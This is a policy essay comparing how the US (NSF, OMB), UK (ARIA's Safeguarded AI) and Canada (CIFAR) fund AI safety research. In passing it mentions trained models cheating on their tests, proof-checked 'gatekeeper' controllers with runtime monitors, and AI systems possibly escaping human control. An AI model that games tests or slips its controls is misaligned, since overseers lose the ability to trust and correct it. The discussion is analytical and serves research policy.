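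Researchers could even choose what the central term, "end-to-end", meant. Nikolai Matni and George Pappas, engineers at the University of Pennsylvania, won one of the first grants. Mallon (2023), in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, describes how they applied the term to a system's life, from design to use. Most people would take it to mean the full system as opposed to its parts. Matni and Pappas plan to train a four-legged robot on hazards they can foresee, then have it recognise unfamiliar ones in use, such as a patch of oil, and collect data on them for the next round of design.

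The standard suits robots better than chatbots, because an engineer can say precisely what it means for a robot not to hit anyone, while it is much harder to define what it means for a whole AI system to do what people intend. Alignment was clearly in scope, since NSF listed "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the failures it wanted to prevent and mentioned methods for inspecting a model's internal logic. But AISI would have welcomed a theorist with a proof about an idealised debate, and the same theorist would have struggled to write NSF's validation section. NSF also required experiments with an actual system for the larger grants.

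### What the call ruled out

NSF excluded proposals that applied existing machine-learning methods without considering safety, and proposals on learning systems that did not also address safety. It excluded research on securing systems against adversaries as well. The most important exclusion for alignment was of proposals that would increase safety "primarily as a downstream effect" of improving ordinary performance measures, such as accuracy on standard tasks.

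Without this scope rule, most machine learning researchers could have applied. A self-driving car that recognises pedestrians better will hit fewer of them, so almost any advance in computer vision could arguably count as safety research. Carmakers already have good reason to pay for such advances, so a public programme that funded them would add little.

Britain's optimiser project is a hard case for the rule because it seeks both more predictable training and better performance. Predictability could help safety directly, since a developer who knows how likely training is to end in a misaligned solution can try to avoid one, even if the model gets no better at ordinary tasks. A proposal for the performance gains alone would have been out of scope at NSF. NSF would probably have accepted the combined project, because the word "primarily" allows a project with a direct route to safety to have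 a commercial benefit too.

The size of that benefit doesn't matter under the rule. A method that cut misaligned outcomes by a tenth and training costs by half would still qualify, though its main effect might be to speed up the development of more powerful systems. A funder worried about this would need a second test that compares the safety benefit with the speedup.

Reviewers would have learned more about the optimiser project from the rest of NSF's standard. The Stanford team would have had to define safety for a trained model, perhaps as a limit on how many training runs produce a model that cheats on its tests. To validate the claim, they could have trained many models with the new optimiser and with an ordinary one, stopped each at the same level of performance, and counted the models that cheated. If fewer models trained with the new optimiser cheated, that would be good evidence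 that the gain in safety did not simply come from better performance.

### Telling safety from capability in advance

Reviewers have to judge a proposal before anyone has run such a comparison, and the arguments they have at that stage may be a poor guide. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether common safety benchmarks measure anything distinct from general capability. The title is their term for presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

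They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics, and put every test on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests along which the models differ most. If B is the table of scores and PC₁ the list of weights, the capability score of model i is (B · PC₁)ᵢ. This score captured about 71% of the variation among the models. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to be less safe.

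| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on overseeing AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike across age, gender and race | 33.2% |
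| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating back the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

For comparison, the capability tests agreed with one another at 67.5% on average. A company could therefore raise its score on ETHICS or TruthfulQA just by training a bigger model. Sycophancy got worse as models became more capable, so if a project reduced it, ordinary progress would be unlikely to be the reason.

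Some of these results would have been hard to guess. Ren and colleagues used two measures of calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. In language models, root mean square calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1% with accuracy, while the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5%. The Brier score tracks accuracy more closely because it combines calibration error with a second term that shrinks as a model gets more questions right. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% confidence, while another is right 90% of the time and always gives 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but in the simplest version of the Brier score, where lower is better, the first gets 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the second gets 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A reviewer who read "we will improve calibration" in a proposal would need to know the measure to tell which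 kind of gain to expect.

Ren and colleagues conclude that intuitive arguments about which topics are really safety should carry little weight, and that researchers should measure instead. This goes a little further than their evidence. They compared different models, whereas a grant usually pays for a method that changes one model. They themselves note that the Brier score can isolate calibration when it is used to compare techniques on a single model. The same objection applies to their harsh verdict on scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems that outperform their supervisors, which includes AISI's work on debate. Researchers in that field use hard question sets to test whether a weaker judge can find the right answer with a stronger system's help. Capable models naturally do well on these questions, but their scores are weak evidence of whether the help improved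 the judge's answers. The models tested are also old now, so the exact percentages may have changed.

Even so, the study exposes a weakness in NSF's scope rule. Applicants had to describe how their work would improve safety, and a fluent writer can describe almost any project as safety research. The validation section nearly fixed this problem, but NSF did not ask applicants to report capability there or include capability in the extra criteria it gave reviewers. A future call could ask each applicant to name a safety measure, show how it varies with capability among existing models, and compare models of equal capability at the end of the project. Applicants working on problems too new to have a measure may well have the most original ideas, and they would need an exemption.

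### Who paid and who chose

NSF planned to spend $20 million, half in each round. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $5 million to NSF for the programme, a quarter of the planned total.

Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe the review process, read proposals and anonymous reviews, and receive project reports. They had no vote on awards, and their employees could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators. Backers of Britain's Alignment Project had more say over individual grants because they could score applications. Any influence the American partners had came earlier, when the programme's goals were set. That seems safer than influence over individual grants, since anyone could read the resulting standard before applying.

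NSF normally sends a proposal to between three and ten outside experts. A programme officer, a scientist or engineer on NSF's staff, considers their advice and makes a recommendation to a division director, who acts on it. Unlike applicants AISI rejected at the first stage, every NSF applicant receives the reviews word for word, without the reviewers' names.

Winners also had more time and fewer checks than those in Britain. Grants of up to $800,000 could last three years, and larger ones, up to $1.5 million, could last four. Scientists had to report just once a year. Only US universities and non-profits could apply.

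NSF announced the first 11 awards in 2023, worth $10.9 million. Most concern machines that act in the physical world. A Princeton team is building a supervisor that watches an autonomous robot and intervenes when necessary. Researchers at Virginia Tech and Berkeley are stress-testing systems that help run the power grid, and a University of Virginia group is looking for rare but realistic situations in which driving software fails. Only two focus on generative AI. A Harvard project seeks theoretical assurances that systems like ChatGPT will behave as intended, and a team from UCLA and Illinois is developing algorithms to check and enforce constraints on what models generate.

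This pattern probably reflects who was ready to apply. Control engineers had spent decades proving that machines stay within safe limits, so they could write the required sections from existing practice. ChatGPT had been out for only six months when the first proposals were due. A standard can favour the disciplines that already work to it, even if it looks neutral between topics.

The plan left about $9.1 million for the second round. NSF selected more investigators in 2024 and then brought grant holders together to discuss their results and what the field should do next.

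### What the grant holders concluded

About 80 researchers and officials met at an NSF workshop in Philadelphia on 26 February 2025. Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) write in *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* that most of the programme's investigators came from control theory, formal methods and the study of physical systems run by software. The organisers therefore also invited specialists in learning theory and language models.

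The participants agreed that designers should treat safety as a primary goal from the start, alongside accuracy. They also thought safety was a good subject for public funding, because industry gives it less priority. They could not agree on one definition of safety. Some defined it as limits on a system's behaviour, such as a speed limit, and others as resistance to attack. A third view was that people must be able to understand the system, so a model that gives the right answer for the wrong reason is unsafe. They did agree that safety depends on context. For example, a robot that spills water is a nuisance in a laboratory but may be a danger in a disabled person's home.

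NSF's decision to let each applicant define safety looks sensible in that light. But it makes the projects hard to compare. One of the workshop's requests was for shared benchmarks with a variety of safety problems and ways to measure them.

The discussion of evidence gave little reason to expect that the standard would produce guarantees for today's AI. Formal verification can prove that a system behaves safely even in the worst case, but it does not scale well and has trouble with properties that nobody can write as a formula. Statistical methods cope with larger systems, but they may miss rare events and depend on assumptions about inputs that may not hold in use. Testing proves nothing about untested cases. Strong formal bounds are difficult to achieve in practice for large language models. Participants also worried that designers who plan for an exaggerated worst case could build machines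 so cautious that they become less safe.

One of the four working groups spent the day on attacks and defences, which the call had excluded. Its members wanted more work on poisoned training data for robots and for AI agents that use other software, and on groups of agents in which one misbehaves. NSF had excluded the subject when the typical system it had in mind was a robot or a car. By 2025, two years later, chatbots and agents were in wide use, safety against accidents was hard to separate from protection against deliberate harm, and NSF's own grant holders were working on both.

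Alur and colleagues also published a list of research directions, from languages for stating safety requirements to ways of certifying AI systems. NSF had begun with a safety standard and no such list, so the list came from the scientists it funded. It is better evidence of what they wanted to do next than of how well the first grants had worked.

### Federal priorities since 2025

In spring 2025 the US government asked the public what a new national AI research plan should contain. The White House's AI Action Plan followed in July and called for investment in interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its answers, and in the control and robustness of AI systems. Transformer noted that it came out a week before Britain launched the Alignment Project. The Action Plan made recommendations to federal agencies and had no budget of its own, so it could raise the standing of these subjects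 but could not fund grants.

An executive order of 7 August 2025, "Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking", gave senior political appointees a central role in choosing individual projects in every field. Seger (2025), in *White House Issues Executive Order on Oversight of Federal Grants*, written for a federation of biology societies, called the order the latest attempt to subvert peer review.

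In May 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, proposed a regulation that would apply this approach across more than 40 agencies, including NSF. Senior appointees would review discretionary awards before agencies issued them, and each award would have to "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities", according to the law firm Debevoise's *OMB Proposes Significant Changes to Federal Grant Administration* (2026). Agencies could still use peer review, but GrayRobinson's *OMB Proposed Rule on Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* explains that appointees would have to use their own judgement rather than routinely defer to reviewers. Agencies could also end a grant in progress if their priorities changed.

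Peer review at NSF was already advisory. In the safety programme, reviewers wrote reports and NSF staff decided which projects to fund. The proposed rule would give political appointees the final decision and let them reject a project for reasons unrelated to its scientific merit or benefit to society.

### Political accountability and peer review

The democratic argument for political oversight is that voters can remove a president who wastes public money but not a review panel. Someone who accepts Weinberg's case for outside criteria might want an elected government to check that grants serve the purposes for which Congress provided the money.

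OMB's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026) argues that NSF had drifted from those purposes. It cites a 2024 report from the Senate commerce committee, which found that 27% of NSF's new grants that year directed funds to diversity initiatives or "far-left perspectives", up from 0.29% in 2021. If reviewers share political views that most voters do not, peer review will not correct the problem, because the same people write and judge the proposals.

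The figures are less clear than they look because NSF required applicants in every field to explain their project's broader impacts, and the safety call gave greater participation by women and other underrepresented groups as an example. A grant for safer robots could therefore mention diversity without being about it. An administration that objected could change the published criteria for everyone without inspecting each award.

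Defenders of peer review argue that appointees lack the knowledge to judge technical work and will slow it down. The AACI's *Statement on Review of NIH Grants by Political Appointees* (2026), from an association of cancer research centres, warned that extra layers of approval would delay research that patients depend on. On accountability, AIBS's *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, an appeal from a biologists' organisation, points out that Congress created these programmes and has long supported merit-based review, so the rule would move power from one elected branch to another.

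The effect on alignment research would depend on who was in office. An appointee could cite the AI Action Plan to support an interpretability grant, but might turn down the UCLA and Illinois project, which NSF said would prevent bias and discrimination in AI as well as align it with human values. Safety projects in NSF's programme could last up to four years, long enough for an election to change the priorities halfway through. A scientist who expects this will prefer work that looks acceptable to either party or that finishes quickly.

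The better argument for accountability supports letting politicians choose research goals in public, before scientists apply. NSF's safety standard directed research from above, as a targeted call for proposals does. Reviewing individual awards afterwards adds little to that control and makes favouritism much harder to detect. Britain's Haldane principle makes roughly the same distinction between setting goals and choosing individual awards.

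Some grant terminations have already come through political channels. Federal records described in FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026) show that DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, initiated terminations across NSF, and indicate that the White House flagged grants to cut.

In September 2026 Congress barred OMB from finalising the wider proposed regulation, or anything substantially similar, until 11 December. By the cancer centres' count, the proposal drew nearly 500,000 public comments, 95% of them opposed. Also in September, the White House dropped a draft order giving it more control over National Institutes of Health grants after senators who oversee spending objected, according to Roll Call's *White House drops executive order for tighter NIH purview* (2026). Lim, Everett and Talcott (2026) report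 in *Trump administration backing off NIH grant order amid pushback* that the plan could still return in another form.

*NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (Van Deelen, 2026) reports that NSF had begun to write parts of OMB's proposal into its own grant rules but had withdrawn them by November. The revised draft restores NSF's established review process, in which recommendations go to a senior scientist, and no longer lists "changes in priorities" as a reason to end a grant.

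The protection is weaker than it appears. FASEB (2026), the federation of biology societies, noted in its comments to NSF that federal rules already let an agency end a grant that no longer serves its priorities, if the grant's terms allow it. NSF's draft also refers to those rules without specifying which version applies, so if OMB finalises its regulation, the new termination powers could apply to NSF's grants without any further decision by NSF. None of the funding bills before Congress would extend the block past 11 December, according to a recent appeal to supporters of science, *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*.

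## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme and its single director

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Parliament created in 2022, takes the opposite approach to the proposed American rule by keeping ministers out of the choice of research and giving most of the discretion to one expert per programme. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million, more than twice what the Alignment Project raised. In 2025 its director concluded that AI progress had overtaken a large part of the plan, and ARIA cancelled an £18 million competition shortly before applications were due.

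### The model from DARPA

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has funded risky technology since the 1950s. The UK government's policy paper *Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)* (2021) set out how Britain would adapt its methods. An expert joins the agency for three to five years to lead a single programme built around their own idea. They divide the budget among projects they choose, visit the teams every week or month, and can stop a project and move its money at short notice.

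The government illustrated how ARIA could work with the example of an industrial engineer who wants to develop a flying personal vehicle. The agency pays her £50,000 to prepare a proposal over three months, then hires her with a budget of £20 million over five years. She commissions research on lightweight materials from universities and on fuel from groups that include companies. Each decision needs approval only from her office director and the chief executive. The government left ARIA's leaders to decide whether to use peer review.

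ARIA calls these experts programme directors. Each one publishes a thesis, a document that explains the programme's goal and the work it will fund, and invites criticism of it. Under ARIA's (2024) selection rules for all its programmes, at least three experts besides the director assess each full proposal, two of them from outside the agency, but no reviewer can advance or reject an applicant. The director decides which set of projects to recommend, defends it at an internal meeting, and sends it to the chief executive for approval. Directors must stay out of decisions where they have a conflict of interest.

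This arrangement makes it easier to fund projects that fit together. Suppose three excellent proposals all offer to build the same component, and a mediocre one offers the only other component needed. A panel that ranks proposals one at a time may fund the three and leave the other component unbuilt. A director can fund one of the three and help the weaker team improve. The drawback is that the person who chose the goal also judges which work serves it. AISI tried to limit this problem by keeping its sponsors off the final panel.

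### What ministers can direct

The UK Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* (2022) allows ministers to give ARIA binding directions only in the interests of national security. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022) give the example of ordering ARIA to end a particular partnership. Ministers appoint the chair and most of the other non-executive board members. They chose the first chief executive but can block later executive appointments only on security grounds. They cannot abolish the agency before February 2032, and after that they would need approval from both Houses of Parliament.

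ARIA's protection from ministers goes further than the Haldane principle because it also covers the choice of subject. Under the *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023) with DSIT, its sponsoring department, the agency, not ministers, decides on the portfolio of programmes.

Ministers keep some indirect power through the budget. The Act lets them attach conditions to ARIA's grant and does not require these to be financial. The conditions usually concern the proper management of public money. A minister who used them to demand more work on AI safety would go against the framework agreement, but the Act does not obviously forbid it.

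### The gatekeeper thesis

David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as "davidad", became the first director of Safeguarded AI and published a thesis in February 2024. The revised version, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), starts from the premise that testing gives little assurance about questions nobody thought to ask. Dalrymple wanted a mathematical guarantee that covered every situation a system could plausibly encounter.

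One candidate use was balancing supply and demand on an electricity grid. In simplified form, the process would work like this:

1. Engineers and AI assistants write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of what counts as safe. The specification might put a limit on the probability that the AI injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.
2. A powerful AI system, confined to a secure facility, trains a controller for the grid and searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification.
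3. A small, trusted program checks the proof, and the engineers use the controller only if it passes.
4. Once the controller is running, a monitor compares the real grid with the model. If the safety check fails, a more cautious backup controller takes over.

Dalrymple called this arrangement a gatekeeper. A typical proof would show that if condition A holds at time t₀, the probability of outcome B at time t₁ stays within a stated range. For example, it might show that if the grid is stable at noon, the chance of a blackout by one o'clock is less than one in a million.

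This approach is attractive because nobody has to trust the powerful AI. A proof can be very hard to find but easy to check, so a program simple enough for people to verify can catch a false one. But people do have to trust the model of the grid. If the model leaves out the crews who repair power lines during storms, a valid proof does not protect them.

Dalrymple organised the programme into three technical areas, each of which tackled one objection to the idea.

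| Technical area | Objection | Planned work |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Nobody can define real-world safety mathematically | A language and software for writing models and specifications and checking proofs |
| Machine learning | Training AI to meet such a definition would cost too much to compete | One £18 million award to adapt leading AI models to write models, find proofs and train controllers |
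| Applications | Businesses would use ordinary AI anyway | Working systems in two to four industries |

The larger hope was to change how competing AI developers and governments saw their options. Dalrymple argued that it could become rational for them to agree to this safer route if it took less than 15 years and delivered more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI along the way. He estimated that people currently expected it to take 30 years and deliver 3%. The plan therefore depended heavily on how fast ordinary AI improved in the meantime.

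Outside criticism did change the thesis. After hearing doubts about whether the tools would suit real users, Dalrymple moved the first applications call from last to second so that industry's needs could shape the tools. He also widened the machine-learning area to include some methods with weaker guarantees. Critics could not block anything, though, and the programme still depended on one approach. AISI's list covered many approaches to alignment, so the failure of any one would have done it less harm.

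### What funded teams could decide

Scientists working on the theory had more freedom than most grant holders. Dalrymple suggested some problems but was open to others, and he expected researchers to switch problems as often as every quarter or even every month. He planned to judge success largely by how much the teams built on one another's work, much as in Polanyi's jigsaw.

The machine-learning team would have been free to choose its methods, but not its objectives or legal form. The first call for that area, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), encouraged applicants to list many lines of research, most of which they would later drop. The host had to be a British non-profit with excellent cybersecurity and a board devoted to the interests of humanity. Companies and universities could take part only by setting up or partnering with a separate organisation.

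Applicants for the £18 million had up to 10 pages for the technical questions and up to 40 for the questions about governance, security and finance. ARIA was concerned about misuse, since a method that makes AI meet any specification would also make it meet a harmful one. The winner would have reported quarterly, rather than monthly as at the Alignment Project.

### How ARIA stopped the competition

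In April 2025 ARIA offered a total of £1 million to up to five teams, each the equivalent of one or two full-time people, to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. It warned the teams that it might fund none of the proposals. The main call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), opened to everyone on 25 June with a deadline of 1 October. Applicants had to write 30 to 50 pages and show that other funders would contribute at least £3.6 million if they won.

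Dalrymple's view of the award changed as new AI models came out. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he said that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests how long a task AI can complete, had also exceeded expectations. He treated this as a trend because it had happened with four or five models in a row.

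The winning team was due to spend 2026 and 2027 adapting general-purpose models to write formal descriptions of the world and prove things about them. If AI companies' ordinary models could soon do much of this, the team might spend two years and £18 million on abilities that would have arrived without it. The software for storing models and checking proofs would still be useful, whichever AI wrote the proofs, and better AI would make it more useful by producing more to check.

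As the 1 October deadline approached, Dalrymple told Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, and Ant Rowstron, ARIA's chief technology officer, that he would probably select nobody. Rowstron asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" It had not occurred to Dalrymple that ARIA could still withdraw the competition, but he quickly agreed, and the chief executive, Ilan Gur, approved the decision on a call. ARIA published this account on 28 November, but the decision probably came in September, before the deadline.

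ARIA then moved the £18 million, nearly a third of the programme's budget, to the tools.

The forecast behind this decision has held up well for software. In one April 2026 test, Claude Opus 4.6 independently rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, which would have taken a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. This test is weaker evidence about the other skills the team was supposed to develop, such as modelling a power grid correctly or giving honest probabilities when the data are poor. ARIA might have hedged by offering a smaller award for those skills alone.

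### A new thesis and a new director

ARIA next changed the applications area, dropping a planned call for applications in physical systems and turning to cybersecurity. The original plan had assumed that companies might not make the most dangerous general-purpose AI openly available, which would have given industry a reason to use it through gatekeepers. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, explains that progress disproved this assumption.

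It let existing projects run to their scheduled end, including one whose team had interviewed more than 80 people about pharmaceutical supply chains. It also left the contracts for the tools unchanged. The change therefore hurt people hoping for new funding, while scientists who already had grants kept them. Under the proposed American rule, scientists might lose existing grants.

By May 2026 Dalrymple had become a technical adviser and Ammann had taken over as director. Another reason for the change of course, according to Ammann's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, was that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The new aim is to make society more resilient by having large numbers of AI agents write software that comes with proofs of its correctness.

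The thesis cites DARPA's HACMS programme, in which verified software components on real systems, including a crewed helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by testers. Verifying large systems this way used to take too much human effort, and Ammann expects AI to change that. One funding call closed on 1 July 2026. ARIA has since opened a rolling call, with applications reviewed each quarter. Winning teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack what they build.

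Only part of this work is alignment research. The programme still funds ways for people to steer and audit AI systems that do research far faster than people can. But a verified firewall, which was Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration, protects a water system from hackers whether or not anyone has solved alignment. Ammann also lists as an open question whether the best AI models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. The programme relies on them remaining steerable, so it now depends partly on alignment research by others.

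The tools may also speed up AI development. Dalrymple expects AI companies to train their models on problems from the open-source toolkit, and called this a "win-win" because models better at proofs would make the tools more valuable.

### Speed and its costs

ARIA abandoned a major part of its plan within weeks, which would be hard for American astronomers, who rank their priorities once a decade. If Dalrymple was right about the trend, a slower funder would have committed £18 million to work that was losing value.

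Some of the harm fell on applicants. Five teams of one or two people, working for three and a half months, would have put in 17 to 35 person-months of work. ARIA paid them, but not anyone else who was preparing an application, and some applicants may have used up goodwill with donors by asking for pledges. Stopping before the deadline was still kinder than letting everyone finish and then rejecting them all. ARIA could have reduced the harm further by paying other applicants for substantial drafts.

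The decision also depended heavily on one person's forecast, and ARIA was about to receive evidence that could have tested it. In the application form, ARIA asked each team to propose measures of progress, test existing tools against them, and predict how the scores would change over two years, allowing for general improvements in AI. The answers would have given ARIA independent estimates of how much ordinary models could do without a dedicated team. The paid teams had been working on these questions and could discuss them with Dalrymple, so he may have seen some answers. Waiting a few weeks for the rest would have been a short delay for a decision about £18 million.

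To his credit, Dalrymple was arguing against his own published plan, which people with this much control over a budget seldom do. The programme also continued after he stepped down, because Ammann had worked on it since before it began. AISI's alignment team did not have that continuity. But Ammann had also taken part in the conversation that led to the cancellation, so the new director was not independent of that decision.

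The main formal check on a director is the chief executive. Kathleen Fisher, who took that job in February 2026, created HACMS while at DARPA. That experience makes her unusually well qualified to judge a cybersecurity programme based on formal proofs, but it may also make her more inclined than most to believe in one. This is a reason to seek an outside opinion, though there is no sign that she pushed the programme in this direction.

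Outsiders have few ways to look into such decisions. Parliament excluded ARIA from freedom of information law, and the government argued that a small agency should not have to process requests. In *Freedom of Information is good, and stops bad things happening* (2022), the British transparency charity mySociety pointed out that very few public bodies have this exemption and that the others include MI5 and the Queen.

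A separate right to environmental information still applies to ARIA. ICO's *Advanced Research & Invention Agency* (2026), a ruling by the information regulator, concerned a request about ARIA's research on cooling the climate. ARIA released the project proposals, and the regulator accepted that ARIA probably held nothing more. People could rarely use this right to ask about a cancelled AI competition.

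Public auditors examine ARIA's accounts every year, and the agency must report to Parliament. In ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026), its chair, Matt Clifford, described the freedom to stop projects and redirect money as "the essence of good stewardship". That is a fair defence of the principle, but it does little to help Parliament judge a particular decision. Before cancelling a large competition, ARIA could, with very little loss of speed, ask two outside experts to spend a week writing the best case against cancelling it, and publish their objections with its own reasons.

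### Evidence on directors' discretion

The British government defended the model in 2021 by listing DARPA's successes, including a precursor of GPS and the network that became the basis of the internet. This list is weak evidence about how often directors choose well, because it omits the failures and what a panel would have funded with the same money. The government expected most of ARIA's programmes to fall short of their aims.

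Better evidence comes from ARPA-E, an American agency that applies DARPA's model to energy. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney used its internal records to compare reviewers' scores with the projects programme directors chose. Directors often did not follow the ranking by average score. They favoured proposals on which reviewers disagreed, especially if at least one reviewer was enthusiastic.

Three reviewers might score one proposal 3, 3 and 3 out of five, and another 5, 3 and 1. A panel that ranks by average score would treat them as equal, but ARPA-E's directors would tend to prefer the second. That preference makes sense for an agency that can accept many failures in return for a few breakthroughs, since the reviewer who gave the 5 may have noticed something the others missed. It could also suit alignment, where reviewers often disagree about which approach will work.

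This pattern shows that discretion changes what an agency funds, but not whether the chosen projects achieve more than those a panel would have chosen. It also shows little about the Safeguarded AI director's decision to end a competition, because there were not yet any scores to depart from.

ARIA is well placed to learn more about how well its directors choose proposals. By March 2026 it had approved 15 programmes, and it now supports more than 200 teams. It already collects reviewers' scores and directors' written reasons, and in 2021 the government promised that the agency would publish what was and was not working in its funding methods. It could start by funding a small random sample of the proposals that reviewers rated highly but directors turned down, then comparing the results with those of the projects directors chose.

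## Canada's separate streams for government and for scientists

At ARIA, one expert chooses both a programme's goal and the people who will pursue it. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which the federal government launched in November 2024, has separate streams for ministries' research questions and scientists' own ideas. Ministries' questions go to the National Research Council (NRC), the government's own research organisation. Scientists take their ideas to CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, a charity that also runs the national AI strategy. An office inside the ministry of Innovation, Science and Economic Development oversees the research agenda and works with similar institutes abroad. The institute has no power to regulate AI companies.

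### Dividing the money

The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) gave the institute's initial budget as C$50 million over five years. More than half goes to the scientists' stream. A grant record from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada lists C$27 million for CIFAR between November 2024 and March 2029.

The other C$23 million has to cover the NRC's projects, the ministry's office and anything else the institute does. The government has not published the NRC's share. Even if the NRC received the full C$23 million, that would be C$4.6 million a year, about a quarter of one percent of its planned spending for 2026–27.

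The two organisations are also funded on different terms. CIFAR has an agreement with the ministry for a fixed sum, so officials can't easily use the scientists' budget to pay for their own urgent requests. The NRC works under a memorandum of understanding between two parts of the same government, which is presumably easier to revise.

### How CIFAR chooses projects

CIFAR's stream is called investigator-led, but scientists apply to calls with suggested topics. The first call, in January 2025, sought year-long projects on problems such as identifying AI-generated content, training language models on machine-made data, and protecting privacy in health care (Hemmadi, 2025). CIFAR drew its early topics from the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review led by Yoshua Bengio, according to Research Money's *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*. The programme's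 two directors, Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto and Catherine Régis of the Université de Montréal, intended to prioritize current and emerging risks over long-term existential ones.

Papernot and Régis lead a research council whose nine other members come from Canada's three national AI institutes, the NRC and the University of British Columbia. CIFAR had invited anyone active in Canadian AI, from any discipline, to apply for a seat with a statement of up to 250 words.

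The fullest account of how the stream works is CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025), a call for projects led by researchers in the social sciences and humanities. Applicants had to explain how their work addressed the institute's priority areas, which are alignment, synthetic content, safer design and deployment, the behaviour of complex AI systems in the real world, and the governance of risk. CIFAR suggested about twenty questions, from what AI regulators can learn from nuclear governance to what "value alignment" means in different cultures, but also welcomed creative topics not on the list. AISI's list in Britain worked in much the same way.

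The council and outside experts scored the proposals, and CIFAR published the weight of each criterion. The effect is easiest to see with two invented applicants. A philosopher wants to work out what it would mean for an AI system to have intentions of its own, and a sociologist wants to study how people fall for voice-cloning fraud. A reviewer marks each out of ten:

| Criterion | Weight | Philosopher | Sociologist |
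|---|---|---|---|
| Potential societal impact | 35% | 4 | 9 |
| Originality and significance | 25% | 9 | 6 |
| Excellence of the applicants | 15% | 9 | 7 |
| Feasibility | 15% | 7 | 8 |
| Mix of disciplines in the team | 10% | 2 | 9 |
| **Weighted total** | | **6.25** | **7.80** |

The sociologist wins because fraud is already hurting people. But a reviewer who thinks AI systems may soon escape human control could reasonably give the philosopher 9 for impact as well, and the philosopher would then win by 8.00 to 7.80. Because societal impact carries so much weight, the council's views about which AI risks are serious will affect which alignment projects get funded, even though scientists propose the topics.

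Scientists have a good deal of freedom once funded. CIFAR asks for one report after the first year and another at the end, plus a short talk to the council and a presentation at the annual meeting. AISI's grant holders report against milestones every month.

### What CIFAR has paid for

By the end of March 2026 CIFAR had announced four sets of awards:

| Announced | Awards | Amount for each |
|---|---|---|
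| June 2025 | 10 Catalyst Grants | C$100,000 for one year |
| November 2025 | 2 Solution Networks | C$700,000 |
| February 2026 | 4 alignment projects, through Britain's Alignment Project | Up to C$165,000 a year |
| March 2026 | 8 projects led by social scientists and humanists | Up to C$70,000 a year for up to two years |

The first ten grants were small, though Brooks (2025) reported in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* that each supports up to two postdoctoral researchers. One went to Bengio, whose team is looking for the hidden reasons behind a language model's decisions, according to iNFOnews' *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*. Another team is building CIPHER, a tool to detect foreign interference. It keeps a person involved in each decision and is meant to help civil society groups spot coordinated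 disinformation.

The Solution Networks are larger and longer collaborations. Academica's *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks* reported that one, led by Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto and Maura Grossman of Waterloo and York, is working on how courts can deal with AI-fabricated evidence. The other aims to stop AI models from working worse for people who speak minority dialects. The March 2026 projects include work on Indigenous data sovereignty and on certifying AI for professional roles.

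Bengio led the report that guided CIFAR's early topics and then won one of its first grants. Mila, the Montreal institute he founded, is represented on the research council. His project is an obvious candidate on its merits, but CIFAR's October 2025 call has no rule on how council members should treat proposals from their own institutes. Such proposals must come up often in a country with three national AI institutes.

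The four sets of awards total about C$4.4 million, or 16% of CIFAR's C$27 million, after almost a third of the agreement's term. Some of the rest will have gone on staff, fellowships and work at the national institutes. CIFAR's first annual review, summarised in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026), also highlights a Mila project on the dangers of companion chatbots and a study of 11 leading models by Toronto's Vector Institute. It is unclear which budget funded the Mila and Vector work, because the ten grants and two networks account for all of the C$2.4 million that CIFAR reported for 2025.

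### What the government asks for

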